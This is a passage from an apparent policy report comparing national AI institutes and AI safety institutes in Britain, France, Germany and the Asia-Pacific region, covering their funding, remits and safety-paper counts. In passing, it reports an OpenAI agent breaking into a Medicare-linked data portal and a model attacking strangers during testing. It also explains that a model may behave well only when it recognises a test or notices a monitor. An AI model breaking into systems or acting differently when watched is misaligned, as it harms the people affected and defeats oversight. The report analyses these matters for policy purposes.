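The institute's influence on ministers is the easiest to see. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", relying on a letter from the institute's directors. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety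 methods will work on much more capable systems. Burnham might have reached the same view without the letter, because he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyber-attack that he linked to AI had forced a government department's services offline the week before. Still, he could check the companies' claims against the work of people who had tested their models and didn't work for them.

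He then asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He didn't announce a duty to accept that help, which shows the limits of the arrangement. The institute doesn't want the power to impose such a duty either. In October it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

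Voluntary access has a reasonable defence. Anthropic gave the institute a model without its cyber safeguards and then published an account of that model attacking strangers. A company facing an inspector that could fine it might have shared less and relied more on lawyers. Testers also don't need permission to study models that anyone can download. The institute has found that the best of these match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so it can study many dangerous abilities soon after they appear, even if a company refuses to cooperate.

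But cooperation has so far demanded little of the companies. They get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined their models. They would have more reason to refuse if the institute wanted to delay a launch worth billions of pounds. A legal right to test models before release would protect the institute's access then, and the government could have a separate regulator enforce it so that the institute's researchers kept their working relationship with the companies. Such a law would also make OpenAI's and Anthropic's contributions to the Alignment Project less awkward, because the companies couldn't respond to a critical finding by withdrawing their models from testing.

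The narrower remit has also meant less attention to social harms. The institute still funds the systemic safety projects, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask. But it has spent about seven times as much on the Alignment Project's grants as on the systemic ones, counting its partners' money, and bias is outside its remit. Ministers could defend this by pointing out that Britain has regulators for equality and data protection, while hardly anyone else in government can test a frontier model. That defence is less convincing because the Turing closed projects on online safety and health inequality in the same year. A British researcher who studies biased hiring software now has less reason to expect support from either institute.

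## AI institutes in France and Germany

France and Germany fund AI research mainly through centres at universities. France funds its centres with grants that last a few years, while Germany made the funding of its main centres permanent in 2022. French auditors reported more AI chairs, students and company partnerships since 2018 but had little evidence on safety. The French government assessed its spending on "trustworthy AI" by how much money French start-ups raised.

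### Four institutes chosen by a jury

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's national AI strategy in March 2018. Its four aims included an ethical framework for AI, but the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on research. The main new bodies were four interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA. The fullest account of them is *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office.

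In April 2019, an international jury picked the four French institutes, which are in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. Together they have 150 research chairs. The applicants proposed their own research programmes, so the state influenced topics mainly by choosing among proposals. The auditors think the jury paid too much attention to the projects and too little to the universities behind them. The jury turned down Paris-Saclay, a major research university. The institutes didn't start work until 2021, and by then some of their plans risked being out of date.

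Only 8% of the chairs, or about 12 of the 150, went to people from abroad. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with moving to France. The government also set up 43 individual chairs outside the four institutes in 2020, and the defence innovation agency helped pay for four of them.

### Nine clusters and their company partners

The institutes' first grants lasted four years, and for a long time the institutes did not know what would follow. In April 2023 a member of parliament, Pradal (2023), was still asking the research minister about the future of the Côte d'Azur institute. The government had announced a successor programme, "IA Clusters", in November 2021, with €450 million over seven years, but later cut this to €360 million over five.

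The national research agency published the call in June 2023. According to ANR's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster*, the four existing institutes applied in a first round without preselection, while newcomers had to get through a preselection based on letters of intent. An international committee assessed the full applications. All four institutes won again, along with five other groups:

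| Cluster | State grant (€ million) | Private money, as % of state grant | Specialities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie (Paris) | 75 | 33 | Health, society, digital humanities |
| MIAI (Grenoble) | 70 | 36 | Systems, energy, industry |
| Hi! PARIS | 70 | 43 | Economics, business, engineering |
| PostGenAI@Paris | 35 | 42 | Law, society and ethics, health |
| ENACT (Lorraine, Strasbourg) | 30 | 48 | Human-AI interaction, materials, health |
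| DATAIA (Paris-Saclay) | 20 | 220 | Physics, cancer |
| ANITI (Toulouse) | 20 | 20 | Aeronautics, transport |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | 20 | 222 | Health, environment |
| SequoIA (Rennes) | 20 | 45 | Cybersecurity, environment |

None of the nine specialises in AI safety. The law and ethics work in Paris comes closest to sociotechnical research, and engineers in Toulouse have good reason to study reliability because aircraft software must be predictable. But the programme mostly steers researchers toward applying AI in particular fields, and the partners reinforce this focus. For example, AEF info lists the Institut Pasteur, a medical research centre, among the partners in the Paris cluster, which received the largest grant.

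Companies also have a say, because the call required private funding worth at least 20% of the state grant. Private contributions total about €210 million, or 58% of the grant, based on the percentages in the table. The backers include Airbus, Thales, Huawei and Meta. The auditors treat this funding as a success because it shows that companies want the research. It also means a professor who wants to study a danger no company is worried about has fewer places to look for money.

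### What the auditors examined

The Cour des comptes published its first audit of the strategy in April 2023. The audit covered research and higher education, the best-funded parts of the strategy, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). It concluded that the strategy had kept France from falling behind, but found that officials had gradually stopped tracking whether the strategy met its goals.

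That audit made seven recommendations, on budgets, the institutes' missions, indicators, coordination, courses, teachers and environmental impact. The last was for an environmental charter that would also encourage "responsible" AI. When the auditors checked in 2025, they marked this recommendation as carried out because every programme now had an environmental assessment, and they didn't mention any other kind of responsibility.

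For its 2025 report, France's Cour des comptes examined about twenty public bodies between March and May, interviewed about 50 people and sent its provisional findings to the organisations concerned for a reply. The Cour is independent of the ministries it audits, so its judgement is more credible than that of Canada's innovation ministry on its own programme. Its earlier audit, *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), looked at AI in the economy and finance ministry.

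The auditors were independent but had no better data. Officials struggled to reconstruct what they had spent in the first phase. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government press kit from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, put investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion, close to the €2.58 billion the state had planned to spend over the two phases. By June 2025 the state had committed about €2.1 billion, and it had paid out only €289 million of the €830 million committed in the second phase.

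Inria, the national computer science institute, estimates that in four years the four institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinates the research strand, so it has an interest in that strand's success. France now has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world.

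It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. The auditors note that AI work at the big national research organisations grew well beyond what the strategy funded. They also cite France's rise from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. But the state didn't commit the first money for the clusters until November 2024, and research grants can't explain much of a rise that fast.

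Nobody compared the chairholders with similar researchers who didn't get a chair, and the report has no count of papers by topic. It does give results for PEPR IA, a targeted €73 million programme for basic research. The programme involved 150 researchers and paid for 150 new doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two-thirds of them at leading venues.

PEPR IA is also the auditors' best example of steering research and its limits. Officials designed it from late 2021 around three themes: AI that needs little energy or runs inside devices, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematics of AI. They included trust partly to limit the risk of AI running out of control. The state consulted widely among scientists, yet generative AI did not become a priority. ChatGPT appeared a year later, and the first money followed in October 2023. Some of the work on trust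 may still apply to language models, but a funder that chooses topics in advance can easily miss what matters most by the time research begins.

### Trustworthy AI and the wrong yardstick

The term "trustworthy AI" is more common in French policy than "AI safety". The auditors' glossary, drawing on the EU's AI regulation, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. This definition covers fairness and explainability as well as technical failures, so it is closer to the broad definitions of safety than to the narrow ones.

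One early project came from a 2018 competition on how to secure and certify AI in critical systems. The project paid for Confiance.ai, which released more than a hundred software components for industry. It also funded research on self-driving vehicles and helped French companies take part in writing technical standards. The work lost momentum when the people coordinating it left, and officials kept incomplete records of the money and results.

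In 2024 the government finally adopted indicators for the second phase:

| Priority | Budget (€ million) | What the government measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 687.9 | People with AI qualifications; France's rank in research |
| Embedded, low-energy and trustworthy AI | 221.0 | Money raised by French AI start-ups |
| Generative AI | 136.2 | Money raised by French AI start-ups |
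| Use of AI by companies | 10.0 | Share of companies using AI |

The trustworthy AI programme could fail completely while its indicator rose, because a start-up can raise €100 million with an unreliable product. The indicator would also not count a public laboratory's discovery of a serious flaw in a widely used model if the laboratory raised no money. Canada's evaluators at least had a target, though a low one, for projects on the societal effects of AI.

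The auditors assessed trustworthy AI and call the progress significant. Their evidence is mostly a list of activities, such as winning European tenders for testing facilities and building a public ranking of language models for French. They don't say whether any French AI system became safer or whether more researchers began working on the subject. They recommend carrying out existing commitments and developing an international strategy on trust.

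### INESIA, an institute without a building

France launched its AI safety institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris AI summit. It is not a separate legal body. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead it together, and four existing organisations do the work:

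- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria;
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses how digital platforms work.

This was a quick way to start. LNE (2025) says it has measured AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems, experience that a new institute would have needed years to build. Testing whether a robot recognises an obstacle is quite different from testing whether a frontier model would help with a cyber-attack, but laboratory staff already know how to design a fair test and estimate its error.

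The drawback is that each organisation has its own work and managers. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire someone to study a single question for two years, whereas the French institute's leaders have to persuade an agency to release staff or find money to hire more.

The French government planned to spend €36 million on evaluating and securing models, under the budget line that covers INESIA. By 30 June 2025, five months after the institute's launch, it had committed none of the money and had not decided which agency would distribute it. INESIA's members could still use their ordinary budgets, but the institute had little to offer them in return for changing their priorities.

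In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The budget is less than 4% of what the state has promised the clusters, but the programme is explicitly about safety. INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents it as part of a French attempt to gain influence through safety expertise, since France is far behind the United States and China in building models.

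### Germany's permanent centres and professorships

Germany has six AI competence centres. The oldest, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), dates from 1988. The other five are based at universities in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dresden/Leipzig and Dortmund/Bonn. These five began with project grants from the federal research ministry. Since July 2022, the federal government and their home states have jointly provided them with permanent funding.

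In its 2018 national strategy, the German government also promised at least 100 new AI professorships. Some of them are Alexander von Humboldt Professorships, which bring researchers from abroad with up to €5 million each over five years. That maximum is more than ten times what an average Canada CIFAR AI Chair received in May 2026, though the German award has to pay for a whole research group. The host university is expected to keep the professor after the funding ends.

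Such offers attract people from countries with AI strategies of their own. Angela Schoellig, who studies how robots can learn without dangerous mistakes, was on the Vector Institute's faculty in Toronto before she took a Humboldt Professorship in Munich. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of AI, moved from the Netherlands to Bonn. Their appointments brought technical and sociotechnical research to Germany, but both researchers were already working on these subjects before they moved.

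The target of 100 professorships resembles Canada's target for chairs. Anyone can check it by counting appointments, but it doesn't reserve any posts for safety. The competence centres don't have a common safety mission either. Germany's most direct recent spending on safety was outside these programmes, in its joint commitment with Canada to fund Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

### Permanent money or renewable grants

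The French auditors thought the German model was better for building up research. In 2023 they criticised the French institutes' four-year grants as too short compared with what their German equivalents received. A doctorate takes about three years, so an institute with four years of funding can be sure of paying students to the end only if they start in the first two years. Five years of funding allows three annual intakes, and the seven years France first promised the clusters would have allowed five.

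Short grants also make it harder to keep people. The cluster money pays mostly for temporary staff, and the auditors doubt that universities can build lasting courses that way. In May 2024 the government announced €40 million for chairs on condition that universities created permanent posts, but then postponed the scheme to the strategy's third phase.

Renewable grants have one clear advantage for steering research, because the government can choose again every few years what to fund. With permanent posts, it mostly has to wait for professors to retire. A professor appointed at 40 who retires at 67 holds the post for 27 years, so if 100 such professors are spread evenly by age, fewer than 20 posts open up in five years. A government that wanted half of them to work on safety within that time would have to persuade people already in post.

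France made little use of this advantage. When the institutes' grants ran out, the state could have asked the new clusters for safety research, much as Britain's research council had required the Turing to change its constitution. It asked for courses and company funding instead. The process was also too slow to keep up with the technology. Three years passed between the announcement of the clusters and the first commitment of funds, compared with six months for the extension of a public supercomputer.

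A government can fund an institute permanently and still influence its research. Inria is a permanent public institute, and the state sets its aims in a multi-year contract. Hcéres, the body that evaluates French public research, found that Inria underwent a "major" strategic redirection under its 2019–2023 contract, which aimed to strengthen France's digital sovereignty. In March 2020 Inria also created a defence unit, which has since run more than 70 projects, nearly all on AI. The state could ask for safety research in the same kind of contract. The auditors want to use such contracts more widely, along with regular reviews, in place of repeated competitions.

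The most promising arrangement is probably permanent funding supplemented by smaller grants for particular subjects. The permanent funding keeps experienced researchers in place, and the grants give them a reason to work on a new problem. Inria's evaluation programme works roughly this way, as does the British grant that lets five researchers in Tübingen study whether models recognise when they are being tested, although those researchers were already working on safety. Neither example yet shows that a researcher moved to a new subject and stayed with it.

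An evaluator could learn more by comparing the share of safety papers at the five German university centres before and after 2022 with the share at the four French institutes, whose funding stayed temporary. Hcéres has already done part of this work. For its evaluation of Inria, it collected the publications of about fifteen institutions, including DFKI and the Alan Turing Institute, and analysed their AI papers separately, but it did not separate out the papers on safety.

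## AI safety institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia

France built its safety institute out of existing public bodies, and four Asia-Pacific governments took a similar approach. Singapore chose a university research centre as its institute, Japan and South Korea put theirs inside larger public organisations, and Australia made its institute a branch of a ministry. The clearest attempt to steer research is in Singapore, where public funders have run grant competitions on trust and safety. Japan's institute is better known for guidance, and South Korea's promised from the start to help domestic companies. Australia's institute began as an adviser without legal powers, but in November 2026 the government said the institute would test models under a planned safety law. None of the four governments appears to have published a programme evaluation of its institute.

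| Country | Host | Start | Status | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Designated by a government agency | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Shared by 12 ministries and agencies | About 30 staff in December 2025 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | Named in the AI law | Reportedly short of staff at its launch |
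| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | Branch of the department | A$29.8 million over four years |

### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre was more than a year old when it became the national AI safety institute. Its S$50 million grant began in October 2022 and came from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, according to the centre's *About Us* page. The centre works on "trust technologies", which include ways of verifying digital identities as well as AI safety. IMDA designated it the safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

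The Digital Trust Centre's new role covered four areas: testing, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance. The centre also became responsible for bringing Singapore's researchers together and providing scientific advice for AI policy, but a new title doesn't change what a centre's scientists study.

The centre does have money to influence researchers elsewhere. Less than four weeks after the designation, the Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call* opened a competition for grants of up to S$1 million. That is more than ten times the yearly maximum of CIFAR's sociotechnical grants, but the projects were to last only 12 months and could not start until mid-February 2025, eight months after the call opened. Only universities and research institutes could receive the cash. Companies had to contribute in kind, for example by lending staff, which probably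 favoured problems they already wanted to solve.

Comparisons with other countries may exaggerate Singapore's safety budget. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts that budget at about A$11 million a year. The centre's S$50 million would come to roughly the same amount if spread over five years, so Weatherall's figure may also cover digital identity and the centre's other subjects.

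A second funder, the national programme AI Singapore, has been stricter about topics. Its *AI Research-Governance* invites proposals on controlling AI agents under three themes: alignment and safety, communication, and evaluation and trust. It accepts no other themes, whereas applicants to CIFAR's sociotechnical call could suggest their own. A robotics researcher who wanted this money would have to propose work on controlling AI agents, which would steer her research if she would otherwise have worked on making robots faster.

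In January 2026 Singapore's government promised over S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with "responsible AI" among the priorities, according to The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The same budget also has to pay for energy-saving AI, training from before university up to faculty level, and helping industries use AI. If a twentieth of the money went to responsible AI, it would match the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant.

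### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also tried to influence what other countries fund. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including American and Chinese scientists and staff from leading AI companies. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong and colleagues. The organisers started from the International AI Safety Report, circulated a draft and revised it after participants commented.

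The list divides technical safety research into development, assessment and control. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to move money between customers' accounts. Development research covers how to specify what the agent may do and how to train it to comply. Assessment research covers how to estimate, before launch, how often the agent would break its limits. Control research covers how to notice and stop a bad transfer once the agent is working.

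The three areas are meant to work as layers that back one another up. If each layer misses one dangerous fault in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But the misses may well be related. An agent that behaves well because it recognises a test may also behave well whenever it notices a monitor, so the second and third layers could fail together. Research on how safeguards fail in combination is therefore worth funding, as well as research on each one separately.

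Getting American and Chinese scientists to agree on a list was an achievement, since their governments compete over AI. Agreement was easier because the list gives no budget for any item and covers so much of technical safety research that almost any safety grant fits it.

No funder appears to have said it chose its grants from the list. AI Singapore's themes overlap with the list, as do many of the topics in Britain's Alignment Project, which opened two months after the list was published. But the overlap could have other causes, since Bengio also advises the Alignment Project. Better evidence of the list's influence would be a funder that added a neglected subject after reading it, or researchers who cited it in a proposal on a subject new to them.

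### Guidance in Japan

Japan's institute opened in February 2024, three months before Singapore's. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and 12 ministries and agencies take part, along with five other organisations, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). This broad membership should help its advice reach the people who buy and regulate AI across government. It may also push the institute toward subjects that all 12 ministries and agencies can agree on.

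Much of the early output of Japan's AI Safety Institute was guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to check when evaluating an AI system and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company with a customer-service chatbot can use the guides to plan its own tests. But the guides mostly collect known methods, which takes far less research than inventing new ones.

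The Japan AI Safety Institute's remit includes research. The OECD's entry *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) gives its purpose as advancing research, standards and methods of evaluation. The institute's own annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), lists evaluation methods and guides first among its key activities. The report is a useful record of the institute's work, but nobody outside the institute assessed that work for the report.

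Japan's government wants a larger AI safety institute mainly so that more people will use AI. In December 2025, a draft of the national AI plan proposed doubling the institute's staff "immediately" from roughly 30, according to The Legal Wire. The draft also offered smaller companies subsidies to adopt AI and urged ministry managers to use it, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. It presented safety partly as a way to "dispel the public's concerns". A staff of 60 would still be much smaller than the technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute.

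The guides could still matter a good deal if ministries put them into contracts. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes plans to give more than 100,000 public officials access to a government AI platform from about May 2026. It predicts that the platform's controls, such as security checks and records of use, will become a standard for suppliers. A software company that wants government business might follow the institute's advice even if no law requires it. The company would then be doing more testing, which is different from a university laboratory taking up a new research question.

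### South Korea's institute and the AI law

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. This makes it better placed to start running experiments than a policy office would be. But The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported concerns that the institute had too few people for its international work.

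South Korea's AI safety institute planned from its first day to support Korean companies. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would help them reduce risks that "hinder their global competitiveness", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Kim stressed that the institute was not a regulator. The institute also launched a consortium of 24 companies, universities and other institutions, whose members described what each could contribute.

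South Korea's institute and the companies it works with both benefit from the arrangement. A Korean company that wants to sell a chatbot in Europe needs to know how the chatbot fails, and the institute needs access to systems to study. But if the institute found that a leading Korean model gave useful instructions for a cyber-attack, publishing the result would serve the public and hurt a company the institute had promised to help. Publishing it would be strong evidence of the institute's independence.

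The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. Article 12 covers the institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists analysing safety risks and cooperating with other countries among the institute's tasks. The law makes the institute more secure than Canada's, which has no basis in law, but it doesn't set how many researchers the institute employs. The Stimson Center also judged the government's preparations during 2025 insufficient.

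The law also puts safety duties on developers of frontier AI. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials called this a world first. The institute is supposed to supply the expertise for safety assessments, while the government has the power to punish companies. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that companies can be fined for refusing a government inspection or ignoring an order to correct a problem. The science ministry has promised at least a year without fines, so the institute's advice had little enforcement behind it for most of 2026.

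South Korea's AI law determines which models are subject to special safety duties partly by how much computing power went into training them. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, called this a poor predictor of risk. It argued that the law should use the country's AI safety institute differently, to test systems already in use in important sectors, track failures and publish the findings.

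ITIF is right that computing power is a crude measure, since two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities. Tests of systems in use would also give researchers data on real failures, which laboratories lack. But a developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model before releasing it, whereas a test after release can find a dangerous ability only once the public has it. The institute could do both kinds of work if it had enough staff.

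### Why Australia came later

Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, but it had no institute until 2025. In 2024 the government announced an advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI, but the institute replaced that body, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *AI on a budget*. Startup Daily (2025) reported that the governing Labor party had promised the institute before the 2025 election.

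Internal briefings released under freedom of information law show what officials wanted from it. Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) describes four teams:

- one tracks new AI abilities and harms;
- one tests advanced systems and does safety research;
- one advises agencies and regulators on risk;
- one handles requests from regulators and checks what they did about a problem.

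Only the second team has research as its main job. The institute has "no statutory powers", and a separate body, the National AI Centre, turns its findings into advice for companies and the public. Officials expected in-house testing of frontier models to begin by 30 April 2026. They also planned performance indicators and an evaluation framework from the start, which could give a later evaluator better data than Canada's evaluator had. The institute has operated for only a few months, so there is not yet much to evaluate.

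The budget drew criticism at once. It averages about A$7.5 million a year, and the first year's share was only A$3.5 million. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why Australia was spending so much less than Britain and Canada. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute would "get stronger and better over time". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, reported strong support for a larger budget at a safety forum in July 2026. The institute sponsors that forum, and many attendees would benefit from more safety funding, but the comparison with Britain is hard to dismiss.

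### Australia's first research and its new job

For its first research, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit, to study what goes wrong when many AI agents interact. For instance, two companies' purchasing agents might each follow sensible rules and still bid a price up to an absurd level because each reacts to the other. The institute's other initial research, with CSIRO, the national science agency, is on alignment.

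Both partners were already prominent in Australian AI research. In the speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, acknowledged a senior researcher from each by name. The institute may have let them do more, or do it sooner, but there is no sign yet that it has brought in people from other fields. Otherwise, it mostly runs tests with foreign partners and exchanges information. Its *About us* page lists joint tests of AI agents and of models in several languages. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes an agreement that allows the two countries' institutes to exchange staff. Australia also has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic that provides for technical exchanges with its institute.

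An accident then changed the institute's prospects. In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor, but he ordered a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the institute among the agencies that carried it out.

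On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. The planned law would require companies to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep those models secure and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Officials told Information Age that the safety institute would do the independent assessments (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government had set aside mandatory rules when it created the institute less than a year earlier.

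If Parliament passes the law, the institute will have legally backed access to models, which Britain's institute lacks, and a separate regulator will enforce it. Funding is a more immediate problem. A branch that costs A$7.5 million a year would have to examine models from several of the world's richest companies, which each release new ones every few months. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from. The new duty could also take staff away from research on agents and alignment, because regulatory deadlines are harder to postpone than experiments.

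## What the institutes have in common and where they differ

No published evaluation of the national AI institutes or AI safety institutes in these countries has measured safety research. The clearest pattern is that governments got technical safety work where they reserved money for it and employed people who could do or choose it. Where professors chose their own topics, the research followed their interests. But safety research also grew quickly in countries with no programme for it, and the published counts can't separate the effect of public money from the effects of ChatGPT, philanthropy or company hiring.

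### The cases side by side

A dash means that there is no public record.

| Body | Safety money per year | Who chooses topics | Main levers | Access to unreleased models | Distance from ministers | Did an evaluation measure safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's institutes and chairs | None reserved | Professors | Flexible funding, computing | – | CIFAR in between | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10M, rising to about C$20M | Professors within themes; officials for some projects | Targeted calls, assigned research | – | Inside a ministry | – |
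| Alan Turing Institute | None reserved | Managers, under ministerial pressure | Conditions on core grant | – | Charity that relies on a public grant | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear; £120M added in 2026 | Its own staff | Hiring, targeted calls, computing, model access | Yes, if companies agree | Inside a ministry | – |
| French clusters | None reserved | Professors and company partners | Grants for proposed programmes | – | Research agency in between | No |
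| INESIA (France) | €36M planned in total | Four public bodies | Existing staff | – | Led by two government offices | – |
| German centres | None reserved | Professors | Permanent posts | – | Universities in between | – |
| Singapore's institute | About S$10M for the whole centre | Funders set themes | Targeted calls | – | University centre | – |
| Japan's institute | Unknown; about 30 staff | 12 ministries and agencies | Hiring, guidance | – | Public agency | – |
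| South Korea's institute | Unknown | Host laboratory, within tasks set by law | Hiring | – | Public laboratory | – |
| Australia's institute | A$7.5M | Officials | Hiring, research partners | Planned by law | Inside a ministry | Indicators planned |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the only body that uses four of the five levers, and the only one known to test frontier models regularly before release. The other safety institutes have less money, fewer staff or both, so the table can't show whether the British institute does more because it is better designed or because it is better funded.

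### How many papers are about safety

ETO's broad count of safety papers comes from its Research Almanac, which also has figures by country. Analysts tested the definition of safety by labelling articles themselves over several rounds. ETO then trained a machine-learning model to find matching articles among hundreds of millions. The model sometimes mislabels unrelated papers as safety research.

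A paper counts once for every country where an author's listed employer is based, according to ETO's *Documentation*. A study from Toronto and Oxford therefore counts for both Canada and Britain. The Almanac leaves out papers without an English title or abstract, so its figures for China are the least reliable.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the latest data, which run from 2019 to 2024. They end before Canada's safety institute had awarded a grant. The table combines ETO's counts of safety papers with ETO's counts of all AI papers:

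| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI papers | Growth in safety papers | Growth in all AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| France | 1,159 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% |
| Japan | 931 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |

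Safety papers make up about 3% of AI research worldwide, judging by the country shares that ETO reports. The shares in Canada and Britain are slightly higher. Britain ranks fourth in the world by number of safety papers, and Canada ranks sixth. About 14% of Canada's safety papers are among the most-cited tenth in the field, compared with 13% of Britain's.

The previous edition, for 2018 to 2023, counted about 13,500 safety papers from American organisations, or 30% of about 45,000. The new edition counts only 11,829, even though it drops a year with few papers and adds one with many. That change of years should have raised the count, so the drop must come from changes in the data, such as the improved records of authors' employers that ETO mentions. Comparing editions would therefore be a bad way to evaluate a national programme.

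Other counts have similar problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, a category that includes work on privacy and fairness. It found 103 from Britain and 54 from Canada in 2025. American papers fell from 788 to 394 in a year, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. Such large changes in one year suggest that a small country's annual count is weak evidence about its policies.

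### Canada minus Britain

Researchers usually remove worldwide trends by subtracting the change in one country from the change in another. If ChatGPT raised safety's share of research equally in Canada and Britain, the subtraction cancels its effect, and any remaining difference might be due to Canada's chairs and institutes.

ETO's country tables give six-year totals and overall growth but no yearly counts. One can estimate the yearly counts by assuming steady growth. If a country published $N$ papers over the six years and its 2024 count was $G$ times its 2019 count, the 2019 count was

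$$n_{2019}=\frac{N}{\sum_{k=0}^{5}G^{k/5}}$$

For Canadian safety papers, $N$ is 1,486 and $G$ is 2.37, which gives 154 papers in 2019 and 365 in 2024. The same calculation for the other counts gives these estimates:

| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, 2019 | 154 | 269 |
| Safety papers, 2024 | 365 | 588 |
| All AI papers, 2019 | 6,112 | 10,484 |
| All AI papers, 2024 | 8,741 | 15,517 |
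| Safety share, 2019 | 2.52% | 2.56% |
| Safety share, 2024 | 4.18% | 3.79% |
| Change in percentage points | +1.66 | +1.23 |

Canada's share rose 0.43 percentage points more than Britain's, which is about 38 extra papers in 2024. This assumes steady growth in safety papers, but the gap would be only slightly larger, at about 0.5 points, if all the growth had come in 2023 and 2024.

The choice of which programme to test matters much more. Canada's strategy began in 2017 and named its first chairs in 2018, so 2019 is not a true "before" year for Canada. It is one for Britain, which set up its taskforce on advanced AI in 2023, while Canada had no budget for safety research until November 2024. If the same data are used to test Britain's programme, the estimated effect is minus 0.43 points. That does not justify concluding that the British institute reduced safety research, and the case for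 crediting Canada's chairs is no better.

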